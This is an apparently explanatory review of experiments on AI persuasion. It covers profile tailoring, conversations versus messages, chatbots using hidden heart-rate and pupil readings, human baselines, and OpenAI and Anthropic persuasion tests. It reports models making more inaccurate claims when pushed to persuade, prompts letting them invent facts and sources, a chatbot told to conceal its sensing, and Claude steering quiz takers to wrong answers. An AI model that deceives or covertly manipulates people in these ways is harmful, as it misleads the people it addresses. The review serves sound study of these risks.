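The openness result is hard to interpret because researchers can't assign personalities at random. Open people may like phone ads more in general, just as Matz and colleagues found that extraverts would pay more for an iPhone whichever ad they saw. Meguellati and colleagues also didn't include a generic ad for comparison in this part of their study. A second part, with 800 people, used GPT-5 and other newer models to write ads around general principles such as authority and scarcity, so it provides no evidence on whether newer models are better at tailoring.

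The donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues, from April 2026, used GPT-4.5. Their generic condition was fairer because its instructions differed from the others only in the description of the audience. Wrongly tailored appeals raised the least in the first experiment. But in the second, the only one where correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones, wrongly tailored appeals received 11.0% of the bonus, practically the same as generic appeals.

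The gain in the second experiment is an average over human and AI appeals, but only the human appeals were new, because Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's from the first experiment. In the first experiment, students and graduates with training in behavioural science wrote for all sorts of profiles. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 bonus. Caffier and colleagues think this closer match between writer and reader probably explains the gain. If so, much of the gain may come from the human appeals. They found no significant difference in how tailoring worked for human and AI writers, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

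Errors in the profile seem to hurt AI-written appeals more than human-written ones. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored appeals 4.55 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for its generic ones. A wrong profile made no significant difference to the ratings of human-written appeals. Perhaps GPT-4.5 follows a profile more thoroughly than people do, which would make errors in the profile more obvious.

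Other researchers have tried to tailor messages using what people write. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested replies to toxic Reddit comments written by Llama 2, an older Meta model. Some versions of the model received the user's ten previous posts or a summary of twenty. Of the 36 set-ups, a few simple ones that combined the conversation with the user's history produced replies that raters found more persuasive than generic ones, but many others did no better or did worse. The raters were crowd workers, not the people who had posted the comments, so the study measured how persuasive the replies seemed to onlookers. Cima and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Bär and colleagues, in which replies adapted to the hateful post could make users more toxic, while generic warnings reduced later hateful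 posts.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from different comparisons. Most of the positive results come from comparing matched messages with mismatched ones, or matched readers with other readers. Compared with a generic message, tailoring helped for Rome but not significantly for the shoes, and it helped in one of the two donation experiments. It gave no clear advantage in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment or in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. These results are compatible with a benefit that is usually small and sometimes absent.

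The choice of outcome could also matter. A voter who already wants tighter limits on immigration can rate an argument for them as very persuasive without changing her mind, while another voter may find the argument irritating and still become less sure of her own view. Simchon and colleagues defend using ratings by citing a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. Squaring 0.41 gives about 0.17, so ratings would account for only about a sixth of the variation in those outcomes. Wei and colleagues cite experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

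A few experiments partly test this explanation because they measured two outcomes for the same messages. When Matz and colleagues showed people one message per topic, matching improved ratings but had no clear effect on willingness to pay. In the second donation experiment, by contrast, tailoring raised donations overall but did not improve ratings of GPT-4.5's appeals. For Rome and the shoes, ratings and prices agreed. Ratings therefore don't always exaggerate the benefit of tailoring, and they can't explain the whole conflict. A better test would measure both ratings and attitude change for the same political messages, some tailored and some generic.

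The profiles may also have been too weak. Teeny and Matz argued in a letter that the null result from Hackenburg and Margetts was to be expected, because GPT-4 received only simple demographic facts and didn't tailor its messages enough. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the tailoring was slight. But they pointed out that party, race, age and gender play a large part in political attitudes, and that campaigns can get these facts far more easily than personality scores. This seems right about campaigns, but it doesn't settle what a model could do with better data. Hackenburg and Margetts expect later experiments to find benefits from tailoring.

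Their original experiment did test whether more demographic data helps, by randomly varying the number of facts GPT-4 received. Each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20). Based on the P value, going from one fact to nine could have made messages anywhere from about half a point less effective to 2.6 points more effective. This is evidence against a dramatic benefit, but a useful one remains possible. No single attribute worked significantly better than the others. None of the experiments above directly compared demographic and psychological profiles, so the main claim in Teeny and Matz's letter remains untested.

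A richer profile also helps only if the model can use it well. Matz and colleagues originally planned to use several personality traits at once, but ChatGPT tended to write a separate sentence for each, so they kept to a single trait. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what various groups believe, or reduced a varied group such as Democrats to its most typical opinion. If so, a correct profile could still lead to a stereotyped message. Their experiment tested neither idea, and they also allow for the simpler possibility that the best arguments on these issues depend little on the reader.

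The strength of the generic message is another plausible explanation, but it also hasn't been tested directly. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion and to choose its arguments for maximum effect, even when it had no profile. This probably produced a much stronger generic message than the plain request for a Rome ad did. A researcher could test this explanation by comparing the same set of tailored messages with two generic messages, one carelessly prompted and one carefully prompted.

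Matz and colleagues suggest that the effect of personalisation depends on the topic, because a trip to Rome offers more to personalise than a pair of shoes. Their own data support this only weakly. Personalisation raised ratings by an estimated 0.31 standard deviations for Rome (95% interval 0.08 to 0.53) and 0.12 for the shoes (−0.11 to 0.35). These intervals overlap so much that the benefit may not differ between the two products.

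Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, tested the role of topic more carefully, in three experiments with 618 people recruited through a Chinese survey platform. In the first, GPT-4 wrote ads for smartwatches and flu vaccination, aimed at people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Matching the ad to the reader's personality had a reliable effect only for conscientiousness and the vaccine. The researchers read the messages and found that tailoring had changed the substance as well as the style. The smartwatch ad for people low in openness covered health data, calls and payments, while the one for people high in openness was largely about creativity and individuality and said little about what the watch does.

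In the second experiment, the prompts required both versions to cover the same features, and matching now had a significant effect in nearly every case. A third experiment covered five more topics, including a music festival and disaster relief, and 16 of 18 tests were significant. This is fairly good evidence that loss of substance can hide the benefits of a suitable style. The evidence would be stronger if Xu and colleagues had randomly assigned people from one pool to the two kinds of prompt, instead of recruiting a separate sample for each.

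They also found that some styles appealed to nearly everyone. Overall, readers strongly preferred the extraverted ad for the music festival, by at least 0.65 standard deviations. More and less extraverted readers differed by at most 0.68 standard deviations, so even the less extraverted half must on average have preferred the extraverted ad. The promoter should therefore send that ad to everybody, and tailoring with these two ads could add almost nothing, even though the matching effect was statistically significant. As in most of the personality experiments, there was no generic ad, and readers compared two messages side by side, which probably makes differences in style more noticeable than in ordinary use.

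It is unclear whether tailoring would make more difference with newer models. Hackenburg and Margetts expect their result to be a lower bound on how well language models can microtarget, and a better model should make fewer crude assumptions about its readers. But it should also write better generic messages, so the added effect of tailoring will grow only if tailored messages improve more. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments in this field use only generic messages, so they can show how persuasive models are becoming but not whether tailoring contributes.

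## Testing conversations that adapt to the person

In a conversation, the researcher no longer controls everything the model knows about the person. A model with no profile might start by giving the voter who worries about her rent a generic argument about border security. If she replies that she wouldn't mind immigration if she could afford a flat, the model may soon be making much the same argument as one that had her profile from the start.

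Comparing these two models measures only the value of knowing about her in advance. The difference could be close to zero because tailoring the argument to her doesn't help, or because it helps enough that both models did it.

### Ways to isolate the tailoring

Conversations also differ from messages in ways unrelated to tailoring. The voter spends longer on the subject, reads more claims and has to put her own view into words. Any of these could shift her opinion even if the model's replies did not depend on anything she said. An ideal experiment would randomly assign people to four groups.

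| Group | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| Generic article with as many words and claims as a conversation | Nothing about the person |
| Scripted conversation, with prepared replies whatever the person says | Nothing about the person |
| Ordinary conversation | What the person says |
| Ordinary conversation with a profile | What the person says and a profile |

Comparing the scripted conversation with the article shows the effect of taking part in a conversation at all. Comparing the ordinary conversation with the scripted one shows the effect of responding to the person, and comparing the last group with the ordinary conversation shows the effect of the profile.

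A scripted model may irritate people by ignoring what they say, which would make the responsive model look better than it is. For example, a voter who mentions her rent might get a paragraph about passport checks. A researcher could reduce this problem by writing the script around the most common objections, so that most replies at least sound relevant. Forcing every conversation to the same length creates another problem, because people often decide how long to talk. If a responsive model persuades people partly by keeping them interested, the experiment will miss some of its effect.

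None of the experiments below used all four groups. Most of them withheld a profile or compared a conversation with a short message.

### Giving or withholding a profile

In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, the profile covered gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each participant got a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue regardless of their own opinion. They had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage. When it had the profile, its prompt included an instruction to "astutely use this information" to choose persuasive arguments.

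Each version of GPT-4 debated 150 people. The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the profile than without it (P = 0.04). In September, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this result in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. After the correction, the odds of greater agreement were 48.7% higher when GPT-4 had the profile, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07). They now write that this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation helped. The width of the interval matters more than the change in P from 0.04 to 0.07, since the evidence for tailoring would have been weak at either value.

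The study also had no group that skipped the debate, so it couldn't measure the effect of debating compared with not debating. People who argued with a human, or with GPT-4 without a profile, tended to end up closer to the side they had been told to argue. People who argued with GPT-4 with a profile did not. GPT-4 with a profile may therefore have seemed more persuasive partly because it stopped people from talking themselves into their assigned position. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between the two versions of GPT-4, and they suspect that the profile changed which issues GPT-4 raised.

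Hackenburg and colleagues tested profiles on a much larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025, their 76,977 participants in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. People first rated their agreement and explained their view in a text box. They then had between two and ten turns of conversation, with an average of seven turns over nine minutes. A random subset of the conversations used personal information, in one of three ways:

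- The researchers added the person's initial rating and written explanation to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models, which means continuing their training, on a set of conversations. About half of these came with the person's rating, explanation and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI.
- They trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. It used the same details to pick the best of several candidate replies at each turn.

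Without personal information, conversations moved people by 8.5 points on average. Tailoring added 0.43 points, making the models about 5% more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues report eleven estimates for different models and methods, ranging from −0.20 to 0.94 points. Some are imprecise, with intervals that reach about 2 points. The estimate with the most data, from more than 25,000 conversations with GPT-4o, is 0.62 points, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.01.

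More elaborate methods had no consistent advantage. Among openly available models, tailoring added 0.89 points when the second model picked the replies and 0.25 when it didn't. Among commercial models in the last of the three experiments, tailoring added 0.35 points when the second model picked the replies and 0.77 when it didn't. Chance could explain both differences.

It may look as though a 49% increase in odds contradicts an effect of 0.43 points, but they are on different scales. Dividing the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 1.81 gives a rough equivalent in standard deviations:

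ln(1.487) / 1.81 ≈ 0.22

If, as in the earlier examples, answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points and people's first and final answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for first answers leaves a standard deviation of 15 points. The estimate from Salvi and colleagues then becomes about 3.3 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.8, which easily includes 0.43. On the same assumptions, their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 5 points.

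So the two studies don't contradict each other, and the larger one is far better evidence about what a profile adds on average. It's still possible that profiles help more in debates. GPT-4 had only three short turns to learn about its opponent, and many opponents were defending a side they didn't believe in, so their replies were a poor guide to their own views. In the UK conversations, people could say what they thought. A profile should help more when the AI can learn less from the conversation itself, although neither study tested this.

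Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also tested the use of personal information in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, where AI models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the US experiment, the model's instructions depended on whether the person already supported its candidate, so even the basic version was somewhat tailored. The Polish experiment included a version without personalisation.

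In Poland, people who talked to a model supporting Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to a model supporting his rival, Karol Nawrocki. The equivalent figure for Nawrocki was 6.3 points. Removing personalisation made no significant difference to either figure. Both figures overstate the effect of a single model, because they compare people pushed towards a candidate with people pushed away from him. In the US, the gap in support for Kamala Harris between the two groups was 3.1 points, but people who talked to the pro-Harris model became only 2.1 points more likely to vote for her.

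Lin and colleagues found one hint that tailoring affects turnout. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the personalised model that backed him raised people's stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points relative to the model that opposed him, and this effect was 5.2 points smaller without personalisation (P = 0.016). But the effect was also 3.6 points smaller when the model avoided facts, though not significantly, and 6.0 points smaller in a condition called "non-specific". All three comparisons used the same personalised group, so if that group happened to score high by chance, every other version would look worse. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such benefit from the personalised model. This is weak evidence for tailoring, but it is worth testing again because the arguments that get supporters to vote may differ from those that change opponents' minds.

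### Comparing a conversation with a message

To find out whether responding to people helps, researchers have mostly compared conversations with single messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two such experiments from May 2024. The first had 1,862 American participants and was about immigration. The second had 1,819 and was about political and social topics in schools. People with a clear opinion got arguments against it, in one of four forms:

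- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's demographic and political details
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 gave arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 introduced no new arguments and asked questions that might lead people to persuade themselves

The control groups read or chatted about board games. GPT-4 had the person's profile in both kinds of persuasive conversation, so the conversations differed from the generic message both in using the profile and in letting GPT-4 respond. The tailored message is a better comparison because GPT-4 had the same profile when writing it but couldn't respond.

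The conversation with arguments had about the same effect as either message. The interview was generally the weakest and had no significant effect when the topic was immigration. These experiments could reliably detect differences of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, so they are decent evidence against a large benefit from conversation, at least in exchanges this short.

The researchers also had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each text in a sentence, and the summaries overlapped heavily across conditions. They wanted this overlap so that differences between conditions wouldn't come from better arguments. But it also suggests that GPT-4 made little use of the profiles or the replies. A model that was adapting to the voter who worries about her rent should give her a different argument from the one it would give a retired farmer.

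Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was clearly more persuasive than a single message. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved them 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. These differences are several times larger than the effect of adding a profile of the person.

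Some of the advantage may come from extra information, but probably not most of it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. In the second round of their first experiment, which used only GPT-4o, the model averaged about three such claims per conversation. Even if its written messages contained no claims, three claims would account for about 0.9 of the 2.9 points. This calculation is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing different instructions to the models, not from comparing conversations with written messages. The remaining 2 points could come from the model responding to people, or from the extra time and effort people put in. A scripted conversation would help separate these explanations.

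It's unclear why the American experiments found no such advantage. The two sets of experiments used different models, and in the American ones GPT-4 was instructed to mimic how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, which may have made it less persuasive. The UK experiments were much larger, so they should carry more weight on whether a conversation can persuade people more than a short message, but they don't show that it always will.

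Conspiracy theories are a natural subject for testing whether responding to the individual makes persuasion more effective, because two people can believe the same theory for completely different reasons. One may distrust an official report, while the other has seen a photograph that seems impossible to explain. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 answer each person's own reasons, and these short conversations reduced belief. The answers were closely tailored, but they also contained facts that might persuade any believer. To isolate the effect of tailoring, a study would need to compare these conversations with a generic rebuttal of the same theory that contained as many facts.

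### Comparing tailoring with other ways to increase persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the model, its training and its instructions. The table compares the gains from these changes with the gain from tailoring. The starting effect is how far people's views moved without the change.

| Change | Starting effect (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information, all methods | 8.5 | 0.43 |
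| Ten times more computation in training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| A second model picks replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| A second model picks replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | about 8.8 | 3.50 |

Model size here means the total computation used in the initial training. The 1.59-point figure comes from a trend across 17 models, from one small enough for a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The trend was clear among open models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models it was only 0.32 points for each tenfold increase in computation, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Grok 3 is probably much larger than GPT-4o, but it was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 9.1 points against 11.8.

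That version of GPT-4o differed from the earlier one only in its post-training, the training a developer does after a model has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI had not published what it changed, so the 3.50-point difference can't show which kind of training makes a model persuasive. It does show that a developer can make a model considerably more persuasive without making it larger. A new version of an existing model may therefore need its own persuasion test, even if its name stays the same.

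The researchers also post-trained models in two ways. They first fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations so far, which added only 0.26 points, a gain that chance could explain. Using a second model to pick each reply worked much better. They trained this model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore reach this level of persuasion without access to the largest commercial models, although it would need data on thousands of people whose opinions had changed.

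In their summary, Hackenburg and colleagues rank personalisation below model size, post-training and prompting. This holds for the open models but is less clear for commercial ones, where the reply-picking method added only 0.63 points. Its interval, 0.21 to 1.05, overlaps heavily with the interval for tailoring. Choosing a more persuasive model or giving it better instructions still mattered much more than giving it a profile.

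The results for different prompts are also relevant to tailoring. Models received one of eight prompts at random, including a basic one that told them to be as persuasive as they could. The information prompt, which told them to use facts and evidence, did best. Two others relied heavily on tailoring to the individual: moral reframing, which connects a position to the person's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the person's views before offering arguments. Both did worse than the basic prompt, by 0.8 and 1.5 points. But models also used fewer facts under these two prompts. In the last experiment, they made about 2 fact-checkable claims per conversation under either one, compared with 22 under the information prompt. Listening to people might still help if the model didn't give up most of its evidence to do so.

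Across the eight prompts, the number of claims correlated strongly with persuasion (0.77), although the interval was very wide (0.09 to 0.99). Across all the conditions in the study, the number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. This is fairly good evidence that information matters, but the number of claims wasn't randomly assigned, and a prompt about evidence changes other things as well. However, in the last experiment, a prompt to emphasise what other people believe produced about 12 claims per conversation and was slightly less persuasive than the basic prompt, which produced about 4. The kind of claim presumably matters as well as the number.

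Lin and colleagues tested the effect of information more directly by telling some models to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, people became 7.2 percentage points more likely to vote for Pierre Poilievre after talking to the ordinary pro-Poilievre model, but only 2.5 points more likely when it avoided facts. For Mark Carney and both Polish candidates, avoiding facts made no significant difference to vote choice. Facts therefore seem helpful in some cases but not essential.

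Profiles may add so little because the same facts persuade most people. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to different arguments. That interpretation seems reasonable for a profile of party, age and stated reasons. But the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from adapting during the conversation, because their models could adapt with or without a profile.

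### The cost in accuracy

Persuading people with large numbers of facts is less worrying if the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

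Models made less accurate claims in the most persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. With the same prompt, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Picking replies for persuasiveness reduced the accuracy of open models by about 2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

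This doesn't mean that the false claims made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt. It was no more persuasive, and chance could explain the estimated difference of −0.7 points. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. A likelier explanation is that a model asked for 20 facts about UK housing policy runs out of good ones and starts making errors. The deception test was fairly mild, though, so it provides little evidence about how persuasive a carefully constructed lie could be.

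For a developer who wants to know the most a model can do, the combined effect of all these changes matters more than any one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information would be most persuasive, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was about 26 points, compared with 15. The conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate. A developer who tested a model with only a basic prompt could badly underestimate its persuasiveness, and adding a profile to the prompt would do little to correct this.

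### Adapting to signals from the body

People decide how much to reveal in a typed conversation, but headsets and watches can pick up signals they don't choose to send. Wei and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could use these signals. During each turn, a headset recorded how much the person's heart rate and pupil size varied between the chatbot's message and the reply. GPT-4 Turbo received these figures and the person's resting averages, with instructions not to mention them.

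Before the main experiment, the researchers checked whether the readings changed GPT-4 Turbo's replies. Four specialists in human-computer interaction looked for signs that replies were adapting to the person's emotions. They found such signs in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the readings and an instruction to use them, in 38 when it had only the instruction, and in 7 when it had only the readings. The readings clearly affected the replies, but this doesn't show that the model understood what people were feeling, since a racing heart could mean anger, interest or discomfort with the headset.

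In the main experiment, the chatbot was given either both the readings and the instruction or neither. It was never given the instruction with someone else's readings, so the results can't show whether accurate data about the person mattered.

Each of the 24 participants had four conversations and learned about the sensing only after the second. Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. After they knew, the gap fell from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer significant. Across all four rounds, participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without them. This difference did not clearly shrink once they knew about the sensing (P = 0.20).

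Telling people about the sensing may make them judge the chatbot more harshly without protecting their opinions, but the evidence for this is thin. A test with 24 people could easily miss a real change in the chatbot's effect on opinions. The announcement also always came halfway through, so ratings could have dropped in the second half because people were tired or had already argued with the same chatbot twice.

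## Comparing AI with human persuaders

If an AI model shifts participants' survey answers by 8 points, the result is hard to judge by itself. The participants may have been easy to persuade, or may have had no firm views on the issue. Evaluators therefore often have people try to persuade similar participants on the same issue, and use the resulting shift as a human baseline. If that shift is 5 points, the model was more persuasive than they were.

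The result depends heavily on who the humans are, because the same model could easily beat an untrained volunteer and lose to a champion debater. If a campaign would otherwise have a volunteer write to a voter worried about her rent, the right comparison is an ordinary member of the public. If it could afford to send a professional canvasser, the right comparison is a professional. A champion debater is closer to the limit of human skill, but few campaigns could find one, let alone thousands.

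### Written arguments and voices

In April 2024, Anthropic published a test of five of its models. It picked 28 topics on which people were unlikely to have hardened views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side. For each of the 56 claims, three people wrote supporting arguments of about 250 words, knowing that the most persuasive writer would get a bonus. The models wrote arguments of the same length. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated their support again.

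The human arguments had the highest average score, but chance could explain their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the five models. The result probably understates how persuasive Claude 3 Opus could be. Its score was an average over four prompts, and the most persuasive prompt across the models was one that let them make up facts and sources. A dishonest campaign would use only that prompt. But the human writers were not experts in persuasion, so the human score could have been higher too.

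Anthropic's control condition was also unusual. It used arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, instead of having some people rate the same claims twice without reading an argument. Hardly anyone changed their mind about the facts, but people may be more likely to shift by a point on an unfamiliar policy question simply because they are asked twice. Such shifts would inflate the scores of humans and models alike, so they matter more for the size of the effects than for the comparison.

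OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which reports the model's safety tests at release, used professional writers instead. Participants either read an article by a professional or by GPT-4o, or talked to a GPT-4o chatbot. The topics were political and included abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. Overall, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated its text abilities as borderline medium risk. The chatbot comparison was uneven because the chatbot, unlike an article, could respond to the participant.

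OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice was fairer in this respect because it compared conversations with conversations and recorded clips with recorded clips. It measured the hypothetical party preferences of more than 3,800 participants, all in US states with safe Senate races.

| What people heard | Effect straight afterwards | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% |
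| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Clip of a human | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| Clip of GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |

GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones, and its clips had 78%. Most of the effect disappeared within a week for both GPT-4o and human speakers. The negative figure is probably noise around zero.

Another experiment, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, compared GPT-4 with human persuasion experts on polarised US issues, using 4,955 participants. GPT-4's messages rivalled the experts' and were more persuasive on some issues. For some messages, GPT-4 impersonated the language and beliefs of a political party, which is a rather crude way of adopting a group's voice. These messages were no more persuasive on average than its ordinary ones.

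### Scoring replies from Reddit

In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) described a test based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. People post an opinion with their reasons, and other users try to change their minds. If a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a "delta". OpenAI collected posts along with human replies that had been persuasive, then had its models reply to the same posts. Raters read a post and one reply, from a person or a model, and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these ratings.

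GPT-4o and all the versions of o1 scored between the 80th and 90th percentile of humans. OpenAI defines the percentile as the chance that a randomly chosen reply from the model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human reply, so these results don't mean that the models could out-argue 80 to 90% of people. Suppose five human replies score 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4.5, and two model replies score 3.5 and 4. The model's reply scores higher in eight of the ten possible model-human pairs, which puts the model at the 80th percentile even though the best human reply beats both of its replies.

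The percentile shows how often the model wins but not by how much. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a model that wins 80% of pairs has an average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the human average, and one that wins 90% is about 1.8 above. These are large gaps in ratings. The human replies had already persuaded someone, so typical forum users would presumably have been easier to beat.

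OpenAI said that clearly superhuman performance would mean scoring above the 95th percentile. The five-point scale could make such a score impossible. If one in ten human replies gets a 5, a model that always gets a 5 will win 90% of pairs and tie the rest. Even if a tie counts as half a win, the model will be at the 95th percentile, not above it. A model could therefore become much more persuasive without its score rising.

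A bigger problem is that the raters are not the people the replies were meant to persuade. Suppose the voter posts that immigration has pushed up her rent. One reply cites national figures on how many builders are immigrants. Another points out that rents in her building jumped when an investment fund bought it. A rater who has never rented might score the first reply higher, even though the second changes the voter's mind. Unlike a delta, which records a change in the poster's view, OpenAI's score records only how persuasive a reply looked to someone else.

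The test is a poor measure of tailoring in particular. Both the models and the Reddit users could fit their replies to the reasons in the post, but nobody asked the poster whether the models' replies were persuasive.

GPT-4o did well on this test but didn't beat professional writers when OpenAI measured changes in opinion. Reddit users may be easier to beat than professionals, and high ratings may be easier to get than changes in opinion. OpenAI changed both the comparison group and the outcome measure, so the two results can't show which change mattered more.

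OpenAI also ran a side-by-side test in which people read two short political messages, as if on social media, and picked the more persuasive one. Models wrote both messages, supporting the same side and using the same prompt, which might call for sarcasm, disparagement or logical argument. People preferred messages from a version of o1 without safety measures to GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time. (The version of o1 with safety measures refused to write the messages.) In the system card for o3-mini, in early 2025, OpenAI put the figure for o1 at 53.3%. The difference could be chance, or the second comparison may have used a newer version of GPT-4o. Either way, the two models were close. This kind of comparison can't show whether either model is as persuasive as a person, or much of a trend if the reference model keeps changing.

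The o3-mini system card repeated the Reddit test and again placed the models between the 80th and 90th percentiles. The GPT-4.5 system card, published in February 2025, reported neither test, and its persuasion results came only from games between models. OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because the real risk also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it at scale and present it over time. This criticism of the earlier tests is reasonable, because none of them varied what the model knew about its audience.

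### Paying people to persuade

Human persuaders may do badly in experiments because they have little reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues therefore paid theirs for results. (Other researchers often cite this paper under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, a joint first author.) The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This partner tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

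People chose Claude's assigned answer 67.5% of the time and human persuaders' assigned answer 59.9% of the time, a gap of 7.6 points. People who ignored their partner would still choose the assigned answer about half the time. Measured from that 50% baseline, Claude's effect was 17.5 points and the humans' was 9.9, so Claude was nearly 1.8 times as persuasive.

The effect on accuracy went in both directions. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right.

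| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had firmly rejected one of these arguments, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People's trust in human persuaders did not fall in this way. This suggests that a single short conversation can overstate how persuasive a dishonest model would be over time, at least if people can sometimes tell that it is wrong.

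In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 beat human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. This result is weaker evidence because Liu and colleagues compared the model with the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of recruiting new ones.

Although the human persuaders were paid, they weren't a very strong baseline. They were members of the public and wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Neither side had a profile of the quiz taker. A profile probably wouldn't have helped much, since knowing that someone rents her home is no use in persuading her about a trivia question.

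### Pooling the early studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 estimates from seven studies that directly compared language models with humans, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point, and anything from about −1.2 to 2.3 points would fit the data.

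The average estimate does not show that AI and humans are equally persuasive. The estimates varied far more than chance would explain, so their average does not describe any particular model or group of humans very well. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates came from experiments with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The outcomes also ranged from quiz answers to ratings of pro-vaccination messages.

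The researchers tested whether the model, the topic and the use of conversation could explain the differences. No factor had a significant effect on its own. Together, they seemed to explain 82% of the variation, and this combined analysis found conversations much more persuasive than single messages. But it also found GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers acknowledge that with only 12 estimates, an analysis with this many factors can fit almost any pattern.

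The meta-analysis contains almost no evidence on tailoring. Only one of the seven studies, the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, gave the model personal information. It contributed one estimate of tailored persuasion from 300 people, which is less than 2% of all participants.

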